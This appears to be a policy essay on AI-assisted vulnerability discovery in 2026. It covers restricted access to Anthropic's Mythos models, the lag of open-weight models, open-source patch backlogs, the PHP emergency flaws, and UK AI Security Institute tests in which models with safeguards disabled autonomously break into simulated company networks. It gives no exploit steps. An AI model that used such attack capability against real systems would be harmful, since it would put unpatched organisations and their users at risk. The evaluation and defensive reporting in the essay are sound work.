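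*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with two older Claude models. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The buffer before an open-weight model matched these abilities was thus 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A long run also cost less with GLM-5.2, at roughly $46 compared with $85 for either Claude model.

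A 90-day deadline barely fits within a buffer of that length. If a finder reports a flaw on the first day and the maintainers patch it on the ninetieth, everyone else has one to four months to install the patch. Most of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found are far behind that schedule.

### Who got the models

Anthropic (2026) announced its programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports much of the free software that runs the internet. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

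OpenAI, the leading advocate of iterative deployment, made a similar exception to its usual practice. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model modified for security work, only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI evidently did not think the public should be first to use every capability.

Defenders could also lose access suddenly. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the models returned on 1 July. Any defender who had begun to rely on them went without them for 19 days.

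Anthropic has since looked for ways to share the benefits of these models without sharing their full capabilities. In August it began scanning business customers' code with Mythos 5 and giving them the results, but not direct access to the model (The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026)). On 9 November it released a single model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safety of this public release depends on how well Fable's safeguards hold. As recently as May, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

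### How many flaws got fixed

Mythos Preview found far more vulnerabilities than earlier models had. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. In about a month, the partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Outsiders can't find out, because partners can patch their own software without announcing it, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

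Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, is easier to follow. The table combines its May update, the dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied at the time, and the November dashboard (Anthropic (2026)):

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
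| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 12% understates how quickly maintainers patch flaws, because many of the November reports were recent. But even if maintainers had worked through the reports strictly in order, the 629 patches would cover only 39% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, leaving most of them open more than five months later. Maintainers have probably done somewhat better than this, because Anthropic misses some patches released without an announcement, and the May figure may include some duplicates that Anthropic has since removed from its totals (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)).

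Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones the company had reported.

By 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, 88% of the reported flaws were not known to be patched. If open-weight models were as far behind Mythos Preview as GLM-5.2 was behind Mythos Preview's predecessors, the buffer would have ended by then. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability, so defenders may have had longer.

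There are too few people to handle the findings. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid by November, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached the maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but many were real flaws that nobody had had time to report. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

Critics consider the project a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%. The comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings are unreviewed and no maintainer has seen them. KIberblick also explains that the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts every known patch. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest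 in the argument.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI scan and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports, but checking every finding is easier at that scale.

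VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers had patched the worst flaws in time. These numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and some attacks go unnoticed.

### The autumn disclosures

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, published an emergency patch for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. At least one of the flaws was in every version of PHP from the past decade. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day, according to Scribner (2026), in *Black October*. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding the problem.

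Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that attackers were already using the flaws on the day the patch came out. PHP's maintainers had a head start, but most website operators did not. Cloudflare gave its customers some protection, even if they had not installed the patch, by filtering out suspicious traffic before it reached their sites. As with spam, an intermediary was in the best position to protect people who had done nothing themselves. Sites without such a service had to rely on the patch alone.

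Some commentators called these weeks "Black October", a label that covers very different events. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes an online discussion that mixed actual break-ins with the PHP flaws and others like them, whose publication does not mean that anyone has been attacked. It also reports that attackers had compromised one software company's update servers between April and July.

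The growth in published flaws is easier to establish. The 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, a record at the time, and 1,413 in October's (Kovacs, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, 2026). According to Google figures, half of the flaws that AI discovers let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine (Markovic, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026).

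Hurried patching can also require extra staff and may cause outages. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with bugs that Mythos had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and Hendrix and Faler note signs that rushed patches caused them. Testing each patch first can reduce that risk, but an organisation remains exposed while it tests.

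Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Most of these flaws are old, and maintainers have to fix each one only once. If models have already found most of the flaws they can detect, the work should ease. However, a stronger model may find flaws that current models miss, and programmers introduce new ones every day.

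### From a small network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack without help, using simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and no defenders. The attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

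The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. Specialists reviewed its design for security, and nobody deliberately left a way in. On 1 December the institute reported its results for three OpenAI models (AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 it completed before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). The quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

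Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that these results have important limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra could not expect to do the same to a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test completely and still helped find the PHP flaws, so a model can be dangerous well before it can break into a hardened network alone.

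The launch of Mythos Preview and the report on Zero Energy were less than eight months apart. The institute also measures pace by how long the tasks a model completes 80% of the time would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

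The length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows 1.8 to 2.8 times in the 4 to 7 months an open-weight model takes to catch up. This gives defenders with the newest models a real advantage, because they can look for flaws that attackers' models would miss. However, machines that nobody maintains will still go unpatched. Toner expects giving defenders early access to work in some cases, but sees it as only one part of a defence.

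Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Who was left out

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* raises particular concern about organisations below the "Cyber Poverty Line", which can't afford adequate security. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, provided somebody there installs the update, but Glasswing doesn't help secure the clinic's appointment system if it comes from a small supplier that Anthropic never invited.

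Anthropic also chose the launch partners itself, with no outside review. Two of them, Amazon and Google, are large investors in the company, though both run so much of the internet that any sensible list would include them. However well Anthropic chose, the benefit of limiting access also depended on what rivals released. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's performance on the institute's test within weeks, and Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only about 0.5% of the flaws catalogued this year. That figure omits much of what Anthropic's partners found, but it suggests that one company's restraint can address only a small part of the problem.

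### What public release would have changed

A public release in April would have let small suppliers and volunteer maintainers check their own code. Independent researchers could also have tested Anthropic's claims instead of waiting for its ledger. There is good evidence that such access is useful. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as the open-source scan had led to by November. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to customers fixing their own code rather than having to go through volunteers.

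This supports a modest version of OpenAI's claim. Public access to a weaker model let companies fix some of their software before stronger models became widely available. But the count comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

Releasing Mythos Preview without strong safeguards would probably have done much more harm. Attackers can download open-source code as easily as anyone else, so they could have run the same scans. As of 22 May, maintainers were known to have patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. Flaws were already being found faster than they were fixed, so having more people look for them would mainly have added to the backlog, while every attacker with the model could have started scanning immediately. Giving defenders a few months' head start was the better choice, even though they used it imperfectly.

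Public access to the model wasn't needed to alert organisations to the risk, either. In May, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". According to Anthropic, news of Glasswing had also led many other organisations to check their code with models that were already public.

Nobody has yet measured whether all this work has made successful attacks rarer, and the adaptation lag has not ended. Patch counts are a better measure than commitments, such as Anthropic's promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. In another such count, Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, says that its Lightwell project has dealt with 400 open-source flaws (Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). But the dashboard's "patched" label means only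 that a fix exists, not that users have installed it. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that shared software needs sustained investment as well as emergency fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and attacks.

### The dispute over cryptography

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, passwords and private messages. The agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it, according to Digg's summary of the story. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5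 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

This goes further than Glasswing, because Glasswing's partners at least learned which of their programs were faulty. The NSA is also an unusual defender because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American government systems, so it has some reason to want weaknesses kept secret.

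The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. GPT-5.5 quickly caught up with Mythos Preview, and open-weight models are narrowing the gap, which supports her argument.

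Flaws in cryptography also take much longer to fix than flaws in ordinary programs. In 2005, researchers showed that SHA-1, a method for detecting whether data has been altered, was weaker than intended. The major web browsers didn't stop accepting website certificates based on it until 2017. If another weakness takes 12 years to remove, a buffer of 4 to 7 months covers only the beginning of the work. Banks and browser makers also can't begin until someone tells them which method to replace.
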